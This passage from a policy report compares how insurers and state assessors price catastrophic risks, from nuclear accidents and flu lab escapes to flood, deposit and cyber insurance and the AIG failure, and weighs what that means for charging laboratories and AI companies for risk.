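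| 1981 premiums, for a serious accident | 1 in 400 | 12 times too high |
| Official study of 1975, for an accident as costly as Three Mile Island | 1 in 33,000 | 7 times too low |
| Official study of 1975, for a core melt | 1 in 20,000 | 4 times too low |
| NRC in the mid-1980s, for a core melt | 1 in 3,300 | 1.5 times too high |

On this evidence, the insurers' early lead in accuracy has mostly disappeared, and the regulator's revised estimate is the closest of all. The observed rate also falls inside the range that Rasmussen's team gave in 1975. Dubin and Rothwell's estimate of 0.9% per reactor-year is the least accurate. American reactors have run for about 4,000 reactor-years since they wrote, so their estimate implies about 36 extraordinary nuclear occurrences, but there have been none.

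The longer record isn't quite a fair test of the insurers, because reactors changed. After 1979 the NRC required better control-room displays, new emergency procedures and emergency response centres. If these made reactors several times safer, the insurers may have been right about the reactors of the 1970s. The record also includes only one accident, so a second one now would double the rate. It does rule out, with some confidence, a rate of one serious accident every 400 reactor-years throughout the period.

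The insurers estimated the risk more accurately than the state at first, when no one knew much about it, but the state did better once it had an accident to learn from. A regulator of new research would have to estimate the risk before any such accident.

### Whether insurers can tell a safe plant from a dangerous one

Insurers' prices can be right on average but wrong for individual plants, and a plant's incentive to be careful depends on its own price. American Nuclear Insurers adjusts a reactor's premium using an engineering score, the Engineering Rating Factor, once the reactor has run for two years. In 1987 the score could lower a premium by up to 20% or raise it by up to 30%.

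Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the NRC's assessments of the same plants and with a safety index that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body, usually keeps private. This is encouraging, since three groups of inspectors would be unlikely to agree if each were guessing. But the ratings may not be independent. Dubin and Rothwell list the plant's regulatory performance among the inputs to the insurers' factor, so some of the agreement may come from insurers reusing the regulator's assessments. The agreement also doesn't show that any of the ratings predict accidents, because there have been too few accidents to check.

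The factor also has a narrow range. With an average premium of $800,000, the best plant would pay $640,000 and the worst $1,040,000, or 1.6 times as much. Dubin and Rothwell cite engineering studies of individual plants in which estimates of the yearly chance of a core melt range from 0.0002% to 0.1%, a 500-fold difference. Some of that difference must come from the analysts rather than the plants. Even so, if one reactor is really ten times as dangerous as another, the insurers' factor reflects little of the gap.

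### Terrorism, Covid-19 and cyberattacks

Insurers did much worse with terrorism. Before September 2001, American insurers usually covered it in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, even after earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The attacks of 11 September then cost insurers $32.5 billion, making them the most expensive event in insurance history at the time. Trout gives the example of O'Hare Airport in Chicago, where the price per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. The old and new prices can't both have been good estimates of the danger, and possibly neither was.

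How well insurers anticipated the effects of Covid-19 depended on the kind of insurance. Life insurers study past epidemics and model future ones because epidemics increase claims, and they fared fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not imagined long lockdowns and took heavy losses. Many of them believed their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled otherwise.

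Cyber insurance has the best record of the three. The main measure is the loss ratio, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims, and Trout gives 40% to 60% as the usual target. In 2017 two large attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet the loss ratio for cyber cover that year was 32.4%. By Trout's standard, this suggests that insurers were charging too much.

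Cyber insurers' loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Trout blames the pandemic, which sent office workers home to poorly protected computers, and counts those years as a failure to foresee a pandemic rather than a failure to price cyberattacks. That is generous to the insurers, who have to pay a claim whatever made the attack easier. Trout also acknowledges that cyber policies exclude or limit many catastrophic losses, and that overall profits don't show that each customer pays the right price. Cyber insurers have done well at pricing frequent, moderate losses, but this report is mainly concerned with rare, catastrophic ones.

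Trout concludes from these cases that insurers price a danger competently once they recognise it but fail badly when they have not thought of it. He adds that governments and other businesses were just as surprised in 2001 and 2020. His conclusion supports naming the dangers in the law, as he proposes for AI, because underwriters then have to consider them. But the two sides in the main dispute over laboratory risk disagreed enormously even though both had recognised the danger and studied it closely.

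### A gap of 40 million over one kind of laboratory

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Thomas Inglesby estimated the danger of making flu viruses that could spread between people. They used American records for 2004 to 2010, which showed four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3, or 0.2% per laboratory per year. Models of how flu spreads gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would start a global outbreak. Multiplying the two gives each laboratory a 0.01% to about 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic in a given year.

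They then assumed that the pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's 7 billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. They estimated 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory per year. At the $10 million per death used earlier, the charge would be between $20 billion and $14 trillion.

Ron Fouchier, whose team had made one of the ferret viruses, started from the same records but calculated in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that an infection at his laboratory would spread to anyone else less than once in 33 billion years. At that rate, even if the worst pandemic in Lipsitch and Inglesby's range followed, there would be about 0.04 expected deaths a year and a charge of about $420,000.

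Fouchier reached his risk estimate by multiplying a series of risk-reducing factors. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) disputed nearly all of them in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*.

| Fouchier's reason | Risk divided by | Lipsitch and Inglesby's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None of the reported infections involved a virus, and only ten people have access to the laboratory | 14 | With no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15% a year |
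| Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary, and people can carry a virus out by mistake |
| Vaccinated staff | 3 | For many pathogens, the records already reflect vaccinated staff |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | The records partly reflect these too, and someone has to notice the exposure |
| Treated and vaccinated staff give off less virus | 100 | Probably 5 to 8, if someone notices in time |
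| Quarantine | 100 | No data support the number |
| The virus is adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | The experiments were meant to show what might happen in people |

Multiplied together, the reductions come to a factor of about 40 million, of which the two disputed factors of 100 account for 10,000. Fouchier called his assumptions conservative but admitted that nobody had measured how well the individual precautions work. As with the two pumps in the reactor, his method wrongly treats the precautions as independent. A worker who doesn't notice an exposure will go without both the drugs and the quarantine. Lipsitch and Inglesby point to three accidents at US government laboratories in which staff sent out dangerous material they believed was harmless, and Fouchier's cabinets would not have protected the people who received it.

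Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate has problems too. They acknowledged that Fouchier's laboratory was probably safer than average, that a virus that spreads among ferrets might not spread among people, and that it might kill fewer than 1% of those it infected. The true risk is probably between their estimate and Fouchier's, but much closer to theirs, because their main inputs came from records and models, while several of his largest inputs were assumptions. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses Gryphon's work to give an annual risk of 0.002% to 0.1% for all such research in the United States.

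An insurance premium would not settle which estimate is right. For $1 billion of cover, Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest probability implies an expected payout of about $1 million a year, and Fouchier's implies three cents. At the nuclear pools' old minimum price, an insurer would charge $1 million even if it accepted Fouchier's estimate.

Either kind of assessor could, however, pay for better measurements. The most useful would be a count of unnoticed infections, which regular tests of laboratory staff could provide. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) examines how such testing would affect the risk of an escape, and mentions that in 2017, 14 laboratories worked on bird flu viruses modified to spread between mammals. An insurer could make the tests a condition of cover. But at a rate of 0.2% per laboratory a year, all 14 together would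 have an average of one infection every 36 years, so an insurer that tested only its own clients would wait decades for a useful count.

A government could test the 0.2% rate across far more laboratories. The United States had 1,362 level 3 laboratories in 2008, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. At 0.2% a year each, they would have two or three infections a year in total, so a few years of testing would show whether the rate was roughly right for laboratories in general. An assessor could then charge every flu laboratory at the general rate and give Fouchier's a discount for each precaution he could show had worked.

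## What pushes an assessor to set the price too low

Better data on laboratory infections would improve the estimate, but an assessor who knows the risk can still charge too little for it. American flood insurance is a clear example, because the government publishes both the premiums it charges and the premiums it thinks the risk requires.

### Flood insurance

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs the National Flood Insurance Program, which Congress created in 1968 and which provides most of the country's flood cover. To persuade people to join, Congress let the owners of buildings older than the official flood maps pay less than their risk justified. GAO's *Flood Insurance* (2014) reports that 76% of policies had such a discount in 1978. By 2013 the share had fallen to 21%, or 1.1 million policies. GAO estimated that the discounts had cost the programme between $16 billion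 and $25 billion in premiums since 2002. It couldn't be more exact because FEMA had never collected the flood-risk information for all the discounted buildings. FEMA had little reason to collect it, since it wasn't allowed to charge those owners the full price.

The National Flood Insurance Program had no debt in 2004. After Hurricane Katrina and the other storms of 2005, it borrowed $16.6 billion from the Treasury in a single fiscal year. Congress cancelled $16 billion of debt in 2017 so that the programme could pay claims from three more hurricanes, but it still owes $22.5 billion and pays about $619 million a year in interest, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Flood Insurance Program Borrowing Authority* (2026). GAO's *Flood Insurance* (2023) attributes the debt largely to discounts that the law required, and says FEMA is unlikely ever to repay it. Some borrowing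 would have happened at any price, because Congress designed the programme to borrow after extreme floods.

Congress tried to end many of the discounts in 2012. Premiums for businesses and second homes were to rise by 25% a year until they reached the full price, and anyone who bought a house with a discounted premium would pay the full price immediately. Strell (2014), in *Responding to Concerns About Affordability, Congress Pulls the Plug on 2012 Flood*, reports that owners and the property industry warned that houses would become unsellable, and that even Maxine Waters, one of the two members of Congress the law was named after, joined the protests. In March 2014 Congress repealed much of the reform, ordered refunds and limited most increases to 18% a year. FEMA's *Legislative Reform* also says that Congress acted because of constituents' concerns about rising premiums.

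FEMA then improved its estimates without waiting for Congress. Owners of houses in the same flood zone used to pay about the same, but since 2021 FEMA has used a method called Risk Rating 2.0 to price each house by factors such as its elevation, distance from water and rebuilding cost. At the end of 2022 the median premium was $689, while the full price was $1,288. The 18% limit on annual increases still applies, so the median premium would take four years to reach the full price, and a premium that has to quadruple would take nine. GAO expected it to take until 2037 for 95% of policies to reach the full price, with a total shortfall of $27 billion by then.

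Politicians from both parties resisted the new prices. FEMA had planned to introduce them in October 2020, a month before the presidential election, but President Trump delayed them by a year, according to *Trump administration fights Republican effort to lower flood insurance costs* (Frank, 2026). In early 2021 Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, intervened to stop increases for some of his wealthier constituents on Long Island (*Why Is Chuck Schumer Protecting the Rich From Flood Insurance Hikes?*, The New Republic). Ten Republican-led states are suing to overturn the new pricing method. In February 2026 a group of senators asked FEMA to halt it, complaining that the agency had not released the data behind it (*Mississippi Senators want FEMA to halt implementation of Biden-era NFIP Risk Rating*, Magnolia Tribune, 2026).

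The new method has survived so far. Trump's Justice Department is defending it in court, and the council he appointed to review FEMA recommended keeping it (Congressional Research Service, *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program*, 2026). So political pressure has held down premiums through the 18% limit without corrupting the estimates. Opponents will have more chances to challenge the method because Congress renews the programme only for short periods, and has done so dozens of times since 2017. The latest extension runs out on 11 December 2026 (NAHB, *National Flood Insurance Program Extended Through Dec. 11*, 2026).

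Some of the resistance to higher premiums is reasonable. Texans dropped 45,000 flood policies in a year, according to CBS News' *As risk rises, costly coverage causes thousands of Texans drop flood insurance*, and some of those households presumably could not afford them. GAO proposes charging everyone the full price and helping poorer owners with a separate payment from the federal budget. Voters could then see what the help cost, and each owner would still see the price of the risk.

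### Ten years of free deposit insurance

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays depositors when a bank fails, using a fund that banks pay into. For almost 60 years it charged every bank the same rate. In 1993 it began to vary the rate with risk, but only from 23 cents per $100 of deposits for the safest banks to 31 cents for the riskiest. According to *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020), the range was narrow because the FDIC had to rebuild its fund after the bank failures of the 1980s and feared that higher premiums would harm banks that were already weak. The riskiest banks therefore paid less than their risk warranted, and safe banks made up the difference.

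In 1996 Congress barred the FDIC from charging premiums to well-capitalised, highly rated banks as long as its insurance fund held at least 1.25% of insured deposits. At least 90% of banks paid nothing at any time over the next ten years, according to the FDIC's *Deposit Insurance*, a chapter of the agency's history of the financial crisis. When the FDIC asked Congress for reform, more than 900 banks founded in the previous five years had never paid a premium. A healthy bank with $1 billion of deposits, which would have paid $2.3 million a year at the 1993 rates, could take on riskier loans without paying a premium until its capital or rating fell.

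The 1996 law treated premiums as a way to fill a fund, so once the fund was full, charging banks more seemed to serve no purpose. Banks' complaints about the size of the fund and the level of premiums had already led the FDIC to start giving rebates in 1950. The FDIC pointed out in 2000 that under the 1996 law most banks paid nothing when they were doing well and a lot when banks were failing. In 2006 Congress restored the FDIC's power to charge every bank, but it also gave credits to banks that had helped rebuild the fund in the 1990s, so the fund hardly grew relative to deposits before the financial crisis. It then fell from $52.8 billion in March 2008 to minus $20.9 billion at the end of 2009.

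The free decade explains little of that fall. The fund had shrunk from 1.33% of insured deposits in 1996 to 1.21% in 2006. On the roughly $4.4 trillion of deposits it insured in early 2008, that 0.12-point drop comes to about $5 billion, while the fund lost $74 billion. The law probably did more harm by removing a reason for healthy banks to be careful, although a premium of a few cents per $100 might not have restrained a bank making large profits from risky mortgages.

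### Lobbying over a charge on research

A small group can lobby effectively against a charge on research when each member has a lot at stake. Such a charge would have far fewer opponents than flood premiums do. Only 14 laboratories were working on bird flu viruses modified to spread between mammals in 2017, whereas the flood programme has about 4.5 million policies. But the example flu laboratory would save up to $100 million a year by defeating the charge, while each person the laboratory endangers would gain too little from the charge to campaign for it. Universities and scientific societies already lobby governments, and AI companies can spend much more on lobbying.

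Lobbyists could also succeed without anyone noticing. Floods happen every year, so flood premiums that are too low eventually lead to a debt that auditors can measure. But if the state charged a laboratory a hundredth of the right amount, nobody would see a loss until there was a pandemic. The estimates based on Gryphon's work ranged from $3.3 million to $8.2 billion a year, depending on two disputed numbers, so a sympathetic assessor could choose the lower figures and defend the choice without falsifying anything. Farquhar and colleagues expect pressure on a state assessor to be more effective because the calculation involves so much judgement.

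If the estimate were too well established to dispute, lobbyists could ask the legislature to phase in the charge instead. Suppose the legislature set the first year's charge at $1 million and limited increases to 18% a year, the same limit Congress set for flood insurance. The charge would take 28 years to reach $100 million.

If the research is unpopular, assessors could instead be pushed to set the price too high. An official who undercharges for an experiment that starts a pandemic will get the blame, but few people will hear about a useful experiment that an excessive charge prevented. Flood and deposit insurance are poor guides to this danger, because homeowners and banks have plenty of political support. The American suspensions of 2025, about half of which concerned tuberculosis, are a closer parallel. Since Covid-19, virologists may have more reason to fear being overcharged, while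 AI companies, which governments often treat as strategic assets, are more likely to be undercharged.

### Why an insurer might charge too little

An insurer has a reason to resist such pressure, because it must pay the claims even if it set the price too low. That reason is weakest for rare disasters. The animal-disease laboratory has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing $2 billion of damage. A manager who insures it for a tenth of the right premium and stays in the job for ten years has a 99% chance of leaving before such a disaster happens. Until one does, the policy looks like pure profit, which will probably increase the manager's bonuses.

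The insurer's owners can also gain from a low price, because limited liability means that they can't lose more than they have put into the company. Suppose the insurer has only $100 million, which makes it judgment-proof, as the laboratory was before the law made it buy insurance. The expected damage is $2 million a year, but the insurer's own expected loss is only $100,000 because it can't lose more than it has. It could sell the policy for $500,000 and expect to make $400,000 a year before costs. The laboratory would pay at least $1.5 million less than it would for a premium that covered the full expected damage, and the victims or the taxpayer would bear the other $1.9 million of that damage.

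Customers usually avoid an insurer that might not pay claims, but a laboratory that buys cover only because the law requires it has less reason to care. It might even prefer such an insurer for its lower premiums.

### AIG before 2008

The most expensive example of this kind of underpricing is American International Group (AIG), once one of the world's largest insurers. Its subsidiary AIG Financial Products sold credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller receives a regular fee and agrees to cover the loss if a borrower fails to repay. By the end of 2007, the subsidiary had sold protection on $527 billion of debt, more than five times AIG's shareholders' equity. About $78 billion of this covered complex securities, many of them backed by risky American mortgages.

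AIG thought it was selling protection against losses that would almost never happen. In August 2007 Joseph Cassano, who ran the subsidiary that sold the swaps, told investors he could not see a realistic scenario in which it would lose a dollar on them. But the contracts often required AIG to hand over cash as security if the debt fell in value or if rating agencies downgraded AIG itself. When house prices fell, AIG's customers demanded tens of billions of dollars. AIG wrote down the value of its swaps by about $40 billion over 2007 and 2008. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion to prevent its collapse, and the government's total commitment later reached about $182 billion.

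The fees were tiny by comparison. If AIG had earned 0.1% a year on the $78 billion, for example, it would have received $78 million a year and needed about 500 years to cover a $40 billion loss. But while house prices rose, the fees looked like profit. Cassano earned about $280 million over eight years and left in the spring of 2008, six months before the rescue.

Bad incentives only partly explain why AIG set the price too low. Its shareholders lost almost everything, and many of Cassano's staff lost pay they had left in the company, so plenty of people with money at stake had evidently believed that the swaps were safe. AIG's own models had supported that belief. The government eventually got its money back, with a profit of nearly $23 billion. But AIG's customers and the wider economy had needed a public rescue that no one had paid for in advance, and AIG could sell cheap protection partly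 because it didn't have to set aside the money to honour it.

### Price cuts and captive insurers

Ordinary insurers face a milder version of the same problem. After several years without large losses, they have plenty of capital and cut prices to compete for customers, which is called a soft market. Large losses then use up capital, some insurers withdraw, and prices rise in a hard market. American businesses' total premiums for general liability insurance roughly tripled between 1984 and 1986, after years of price-cutting. Trout notes that insurers under pressure to underprice may also put less effort into preventing losses.

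A soft market in insurance for laboratory pandemics could last for generations, because claims would be too rare to reveal that prices had fallen too far. Trout says that insurers in a new market may also deliberately underprice at first, to win customers and to collect claims data sooner than their rivals. This makes sense for frequent, small losses, because an insurer can use a year or two of claims to correct its prices. An insurer that tried it with pandemics would collect premiums but learn almost nothing about whether its prices were right. Trout expects most insurers to avoid new catastrophic risks altogether, which is more prudent but leaves the least worried insurers to sell the coverage.

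An experienced insurer might hold its price and wait for cheaper competitors to fail, but if that takes 50 years, it will have lost its customers long before. Nuclear insurance has been steadier, which Trout attributes to its having so few sellers. A single seller can keep its prices up, though it can also overcharge.

Companies that insure themselves through captives, which are insurers they own, can avoid the market price. If a laboratory's owner pays its captive $50,000 for a $2 billion policy, the money stays within the same group, so nobody there loses by setting the premium too low. The captive may also have little capital. Vermont, the leading American home for captives, can license one with as little as $250,000, although its regulators can demand more. A government that accepted such a policy as proof of insurance would get no independent estimate of the risk.

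A captive can still be useful if it buys reinsurance for most of the loss, because an outside company then has to inspect the laboratory and set a price. A mutual, which Trout prefers for frontier AI, avoids part of the problem. Its members pay for one another's accidents, so each has a reason to object if a careless member pays too little. But they would all save money in the short run if the mutual charged everyone too little and kept small reserves.

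### Keeping insurers solvent

The usual defence against underfunded insurers is a rule about capital, such as Europe's 1-in-200-year standard. American regulators also take increasing control of an insurer as its capital runs down. These rules force an insurer to care about losses that its owners could otherwise leave to the public. But a 1-in-200 standard can miss the accidents that matter most here. An insurer whose only client was the animal-disease laboratory could meet the standard without being able to pay for an escape, because an escape happens in only one year in 1,000. If it insured ten such laboratories, the chance of at least one escape would be about 1 in 100, and the rule would require it to hold the money. For pandemics with a one-in-a-million chance per laboratory, it would have to insure about 5,000 laboratories before the rule required it to hold enough to pay for one.

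A stricter law could require insurers to set aside the full amount of every catastrophe policy, as investors in a catastrophe bond do. Insurers could not then profit from their own bankruptcy. The cover would be expensive, because insuring a single laboratory would require keeping $2 billion in safe investments, but that money would make the insurer's promise to pay credible.

Rating agencies provide a second check by grading insurers on their ability to pay claims. A legislature could require laboratories to use an insurer with a high grade, as Trout proposes for AI companies. AIG's ratings show the limits of this check. The company had the top credit rating until 2005, which helped it sell swaps without posting collateral at the start, and Standard & Poor's still rated it AA− until the day before the rescue. Rating agencies are more likely to notice that an insurer is gradually running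 out of money than that it has misjudged a kind of disaster that has never happened.

### Keeping a state assessor honest

Independence from ministers would protect a state assessor from some pressure, but the FDIC's experience suggests that it would not be enough. The FDIC had its own income and wanted to charge every bank, and Congress passed a law against it. Independence can at most make politicians act in the open. If a legislature wants to charge a laboratory less than its expected harm, it should have to vote for a discount, with the assessor's full estimate published next to it.

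Publishing the method would also help outsiders spot a convenient assumption. GAO recommended in 2023 that FEMA publish a yearly report on how far its flood premiums fell short of the risk. FEMA agreed, but in September 2025 it was still preparing the first one. Meanwhile, opponents could cite the lack of data against FEMA's new prices, which GAO considered much more accurate than the old ones. An assessor of pathogen research would have to keep some of its evidence about theft and misuse secret, but it could at least publish its calculation for accidents and let reviewers with security clearance check the rest.

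Outside review works best when the reviewers don't depend on the agency or on the people it charges. The 1977 review of the reactor study led the nuclear regulator to withdraw its endorsement of the study's summary and stop treating the overall risk figure as reliable. But reviewers can't make a legislature correct a price they have shown to be wrong. The FDIC publicly criticised the law that bound it, and Congress took ten years to change that law. GAO has criticised flood pricing for decades, and Congress has still not acted on its proposals for flood insurance.

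Using insurers would not free the scheme from such decisions, because the state also supervises insurers. Regulators failed to limit AIG's swaps partly because the law did not treat them as insurance, so state insurance supervisors could not demand reserves against them. The federal agency that oversaw the whole group specialised in savings banks. States did supervise AIG's ordinary insurance companies, yet its life insurers lost about $20 billion in 2008 by investing in mortgage securities.

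A supervisor of laboratory insurance would have to decide how likely a pandemic was before it could set an insurer's capital requirement. Suppose one insurer covered all 14 of the bird flu laboratories. At the highest probability that Lipsitch and Inglesby gave, there would be about a 1.4% chance each year that one of the laboratories caused a pandemic, so a 1-in-200 rule would require the insurer to hold enough capital to pay up to the limit of its policy. At their lowest probability, the chance would be 0.14%, and the rule would not require the insurer to hold any capital for a pandemic. On Fouchier's estimate, the chance would be practically zero. Insurers would have a financial incentive to lobby the supervisor to use the lowest figure.

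## Whether a price on risk makes the risk-taker safer

Even a correct price on risk protects the public only if the people who pay it act more safely as a result. The closest thing to a direct test comes from American petrol stations. In 1995 Michigan stopped using a state fund to pay for leaks from underground fuel tanks and left station owners to buy private insurance, while Illinois and Indiana kept their funds. Leaks then fell further in Michigan than in either neighbour.

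### Michigan's fuel tanks

Before 1990 nearly all underground fuel tanks were made of bare steel, which can rust and leak petrol into drinking water. Cleaning up a bad leak could cost more than a small station would ever earn, so many owners were judgment-proof, meaning they could not pay for the damage they caused. In 1988 federal regulators told owners to arrange at least $1 million of cover per leak, from an insurer or a state fund. Owners protested that insurance was scarce and expensive, and many states set up funds. An owner typically paid the fund about $100 a year per tank, whatever the tank's condition, and a tax on fuel covered most of the cost.

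By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims. From July 1995 Michigan tank owners had to find an insurer, and the price depended on the tank. One large insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank over 35 years old.

*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared the three states over 14 years, using records for each site and about 236,000 tanks.

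| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 3.95 |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 2.42 |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 1.77 |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules gave owners until the end of 1998 to protect or replace old tanks. But Michigan's annual rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's, or 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Across about 26,000 sites, that means about 400 fewer leaks a year, or more than 3,000 over eight years. At an average of $125,000 per clean-up, Yin and colleagues estimate the saving at more than $400 million.

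They calculated their figure by assuming that, without the switch, Michigan's rate would have fallen by the same number of leaks per 100 sites as Illinois's. Michigan had older tanks and more leaks to begin with, so its rate had further to fall. If it had instead fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, 46%, it would have reached 3.50. The switch would then account for about 2,000 avoided leaks and $245 million. That is still a large effect, although neither figure subtracts what owners spent on better tanks.

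About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from sites that stayed open throughout. Their owners cut the average number of tanks per site by 16%, while the number hardly changed in the other two states. They also kept the number of tanks over 20 years old from rising, though it rose elsewhere. The premiums made this worthwhile. An owner with three 25-year-old single-walled tanks could save about $3,300 by replacing them a year earlier, and Yin and colleagues estimate that bringing the work forward cost about $2,700.

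The other half came from closures. Owners in Michigan and Illinois shut about the same share of their sites, but the Michigan sites that closed had been leaking more. Insurers probably contributed, since old tanks were expensive to insure and some insurers would not cover them at all.

Yin and colleagues doubt that owners hid leaks to protect their premiums, because a leak is hard to hide for long. State inspectors visited 30% to 40% of Michigan's sites each year, buyers normally tested the soil before purchase, and owners risked a fine of $11,000 a day for not reporting a suspected leak.

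Something nobody measured could still have changed at the same time as a single state's switch. The researchers wanted others to repeat the study, and in a summary for the Cato Institute they listed nine more states that had closed their funds to new claims between 1996 and 2007.

### Insurers or risk-based prices

In Michigan, private companies replaced the state, the average price rose, and the price began to vary with the risk, all at the same time. The study can't fully separate the effects of these changes. A price based on age gives owners a reason to replace old tanks, but an owner might take a spare tank out of use simply because every tank had become more expensive to insure.

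A state could have used the same price list, because the prices depended mainly on a tank's age, material, walls, contents and size and on the site's past leaks. Michigan's records included the installation date of 86% of its tanks. The study is good evidence for risk-based prices but much weaker evidence for private insurers. It also counts against the simplest form of state assessment, in which every laboratory doing similar experiments pays the same charge.

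The insurers were free to charge those prices. The station owners whose protests had produced the $100 fee would presumably have fought a state fee of $1,850. An official at the federal Environmental Protection Agency told Yin and colleagues that owners and state legislators tended to think of clean-up money as an entitlement. State funds could often refuse to pay owners who had broken the technical rules, but they were reluctant because the leak might then go on polluting the water. A state body that charged laboratories would avoid this second problem because it would not also be paying for the accidents.

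### Why pandemics are harder to price than leaks

Trout cites the tank study as evidence that insurance reduces catastrophic pollution, but it is better evidence that insurance can work for frequent, moderate losses, where he expects less from it. He groups tank leaks with oil spills and contrasts them with frequent, minor pollution, where studies have found that insurance helped only a little or made companies more careless. But Michigan had about four tank leaks a day in the early 1990s, and a $125,000 clean-up could ruin a small station but would probably not be a catastrophe for anyone else.

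Insurers of fuel tanks could see within a year or two which kinds leaked. The average clean-up cost only an eighth of the required cover, so a premium could reflect nearly all the expected harm. Petrol in the soil under a station is also easy to trace to its source. An insurer of flu laboratories, by contrast, would have almost no claims to learn from, could cover only a tiny fraction of a pandemic's damage, and might never find out which laboratory caused it.

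Laboratories would probably respond to prices as station owners did if the price depended on something they could change. A discount for having better air filters, for example, should lead more laboratories to buy them. But to set the discount, someone would first have to know how much the filters reduce the chance of a pandemic.

### What went wrong with cyber insurance

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would use claims to learn which precautions worked, then offer discounts to companies that adopted them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* that the market grew but did little to improve security.

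One reason was that insurers lacked data. The law made companies disclose thefts of personal information but not most other attacks, and few companies voluntarily disclosed attacks that would embarrass them. Attackers also changed their methods, so old claims were a poor guide to new ones. In 2019 and 2020 insurers failed to foresee a surge in ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

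Insurers also struggled to tell a secure company from an insecure one. Most relied on long questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it asked staff for a second proof of identity besides a password, yet have forgotten to protect some old accounts. Schwarcz and Wolff add in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that insurers avoided more thorough checks for fear of losing customers to less demanding competitors. Most insurers simply based premiums on a company's revenue and industry.

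Suppose a hospital pays $300,000 a year for cyber cover and could spend $50,000 on security to reduce its expected claims by $100,000. If the premium depends only on the hospital's revenue, the insurer keeps the whole $100,000. The hospital has no reason to spend the money unless it worries about losses the policy doesn't cover.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder still. Companies can keep many AI incidents quiet, the technology changes quickly, and most insurers lack staff who could examine a model. Experts also disagree about which precautions make an AI system safe, so an insurer wouldn't know what to demand. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require tests, audits and reports of harm. They concede that regulators would face many of the same difficulties, which weakens the case for having regulators judge individual companies. Their case for compulsory reporting is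 stronger. The American government waited for insurers to collect data on cyberattacks, and Congress didn't pass a broad reporting law until 2022, twenty years after California's first law on data breaches.

They don't compare insured companies with similar uninsured ones, so they can't show how secure companies would have been without insurance, a gap the tank study doesn't have. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington research institute CSIS, insurers' requirements largely determined how companies handled cybersecurity in practice. But CSIS agrees that the market took about 20 years to mature and that insurers never developed a good way to verify what customers told them. CSIS wants governments to license independent organisations to check companies' AI systems.

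Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously, some with the help of cloud companies that already hold much of the information. They have also agreed on a few precautions that every customer must take. An AI insurer could similarly pay people to attack a customer's system and see what it does. Sharkey and Abraham (2025), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect the market to supply cover for AI as it has for earlier kinds of liability, though an insurer can supply cover without making its customers any safer.

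For accidents, a flu laboratory is more like a fuel tank than a computer network, because an inspector can test its air filters and nobody is trying to get around them. A thief might look for weaknesses, so an insurer that could judge the risk of an accidental escape might still be as bad at judging the risk of theft as cyber insurers were at foreseeing ransomware.

### Whether a crude price is better than none

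Trout's other reply is that even a premium based only on size can limit the amount of risky activity. Economists distinguish how much of an activity people do from how carefully they do it, and total harm depends on both. The harm from driving, for example, depends on how far people drive as well as how carefully.

Suppose a company's AI agents carry out 100 million tasks a year, with an expected harm of 10 cents each, or $10 million in total. If an insurer charges 10 cents a task, the company will drop the tasks worth less than 10 cents to it. If it drops 20 million, the expected harm falls to $8 million. A safeguard costing 2 cents a task might halve the harm from every task, but the company would have no reason to buy it because the premium would stay at 10 cents.

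Trout's argument is sound for harms that grow with use, but it works less well for the disasters he most wants to prevent. A company that loses a fifth of its customers may still serve the one who wants to make a weapon, and a thief who steals the model doesn't need to be a customer.

The argument applies equally to a charge set by the state. A flat charge on every laboratory that handles a dangerous flu virus would lead some of them to stop, even if it gave the rest no reason to become safer. So Trout's reply is a good reason to charge laboratories before anyone can measure each project's risk accurately, but not a reason to have insurers do it. The charge would have to be large enough for laboratories to notice, which Michigan's $100 fee was not.

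### A simulation of reactor owners

Dubin and Rothwell used a mathematical model to study how a risk-based price might affect nuclear safety. American regulators had set no general deadline for the control-room displays and other safety measures they ordered after Three Mile Island. A plant owner could save money by waiting, because the equipment would get cheaper as other plants installed it.

In the model, the first owners to install the system pay $17 million, and half of that cost falls by 10% a year for those who wait. The system reduces a reactor's yearly chance of an accident from 0.03% to 0.027%. Dubin and Rothwell calculated how long an owner maximizing profit would wait under either of two rules for sharing the cost of an accident at any plant. Either every owner paid the same share, as the law requires, or plants with the new system paid 30% less.

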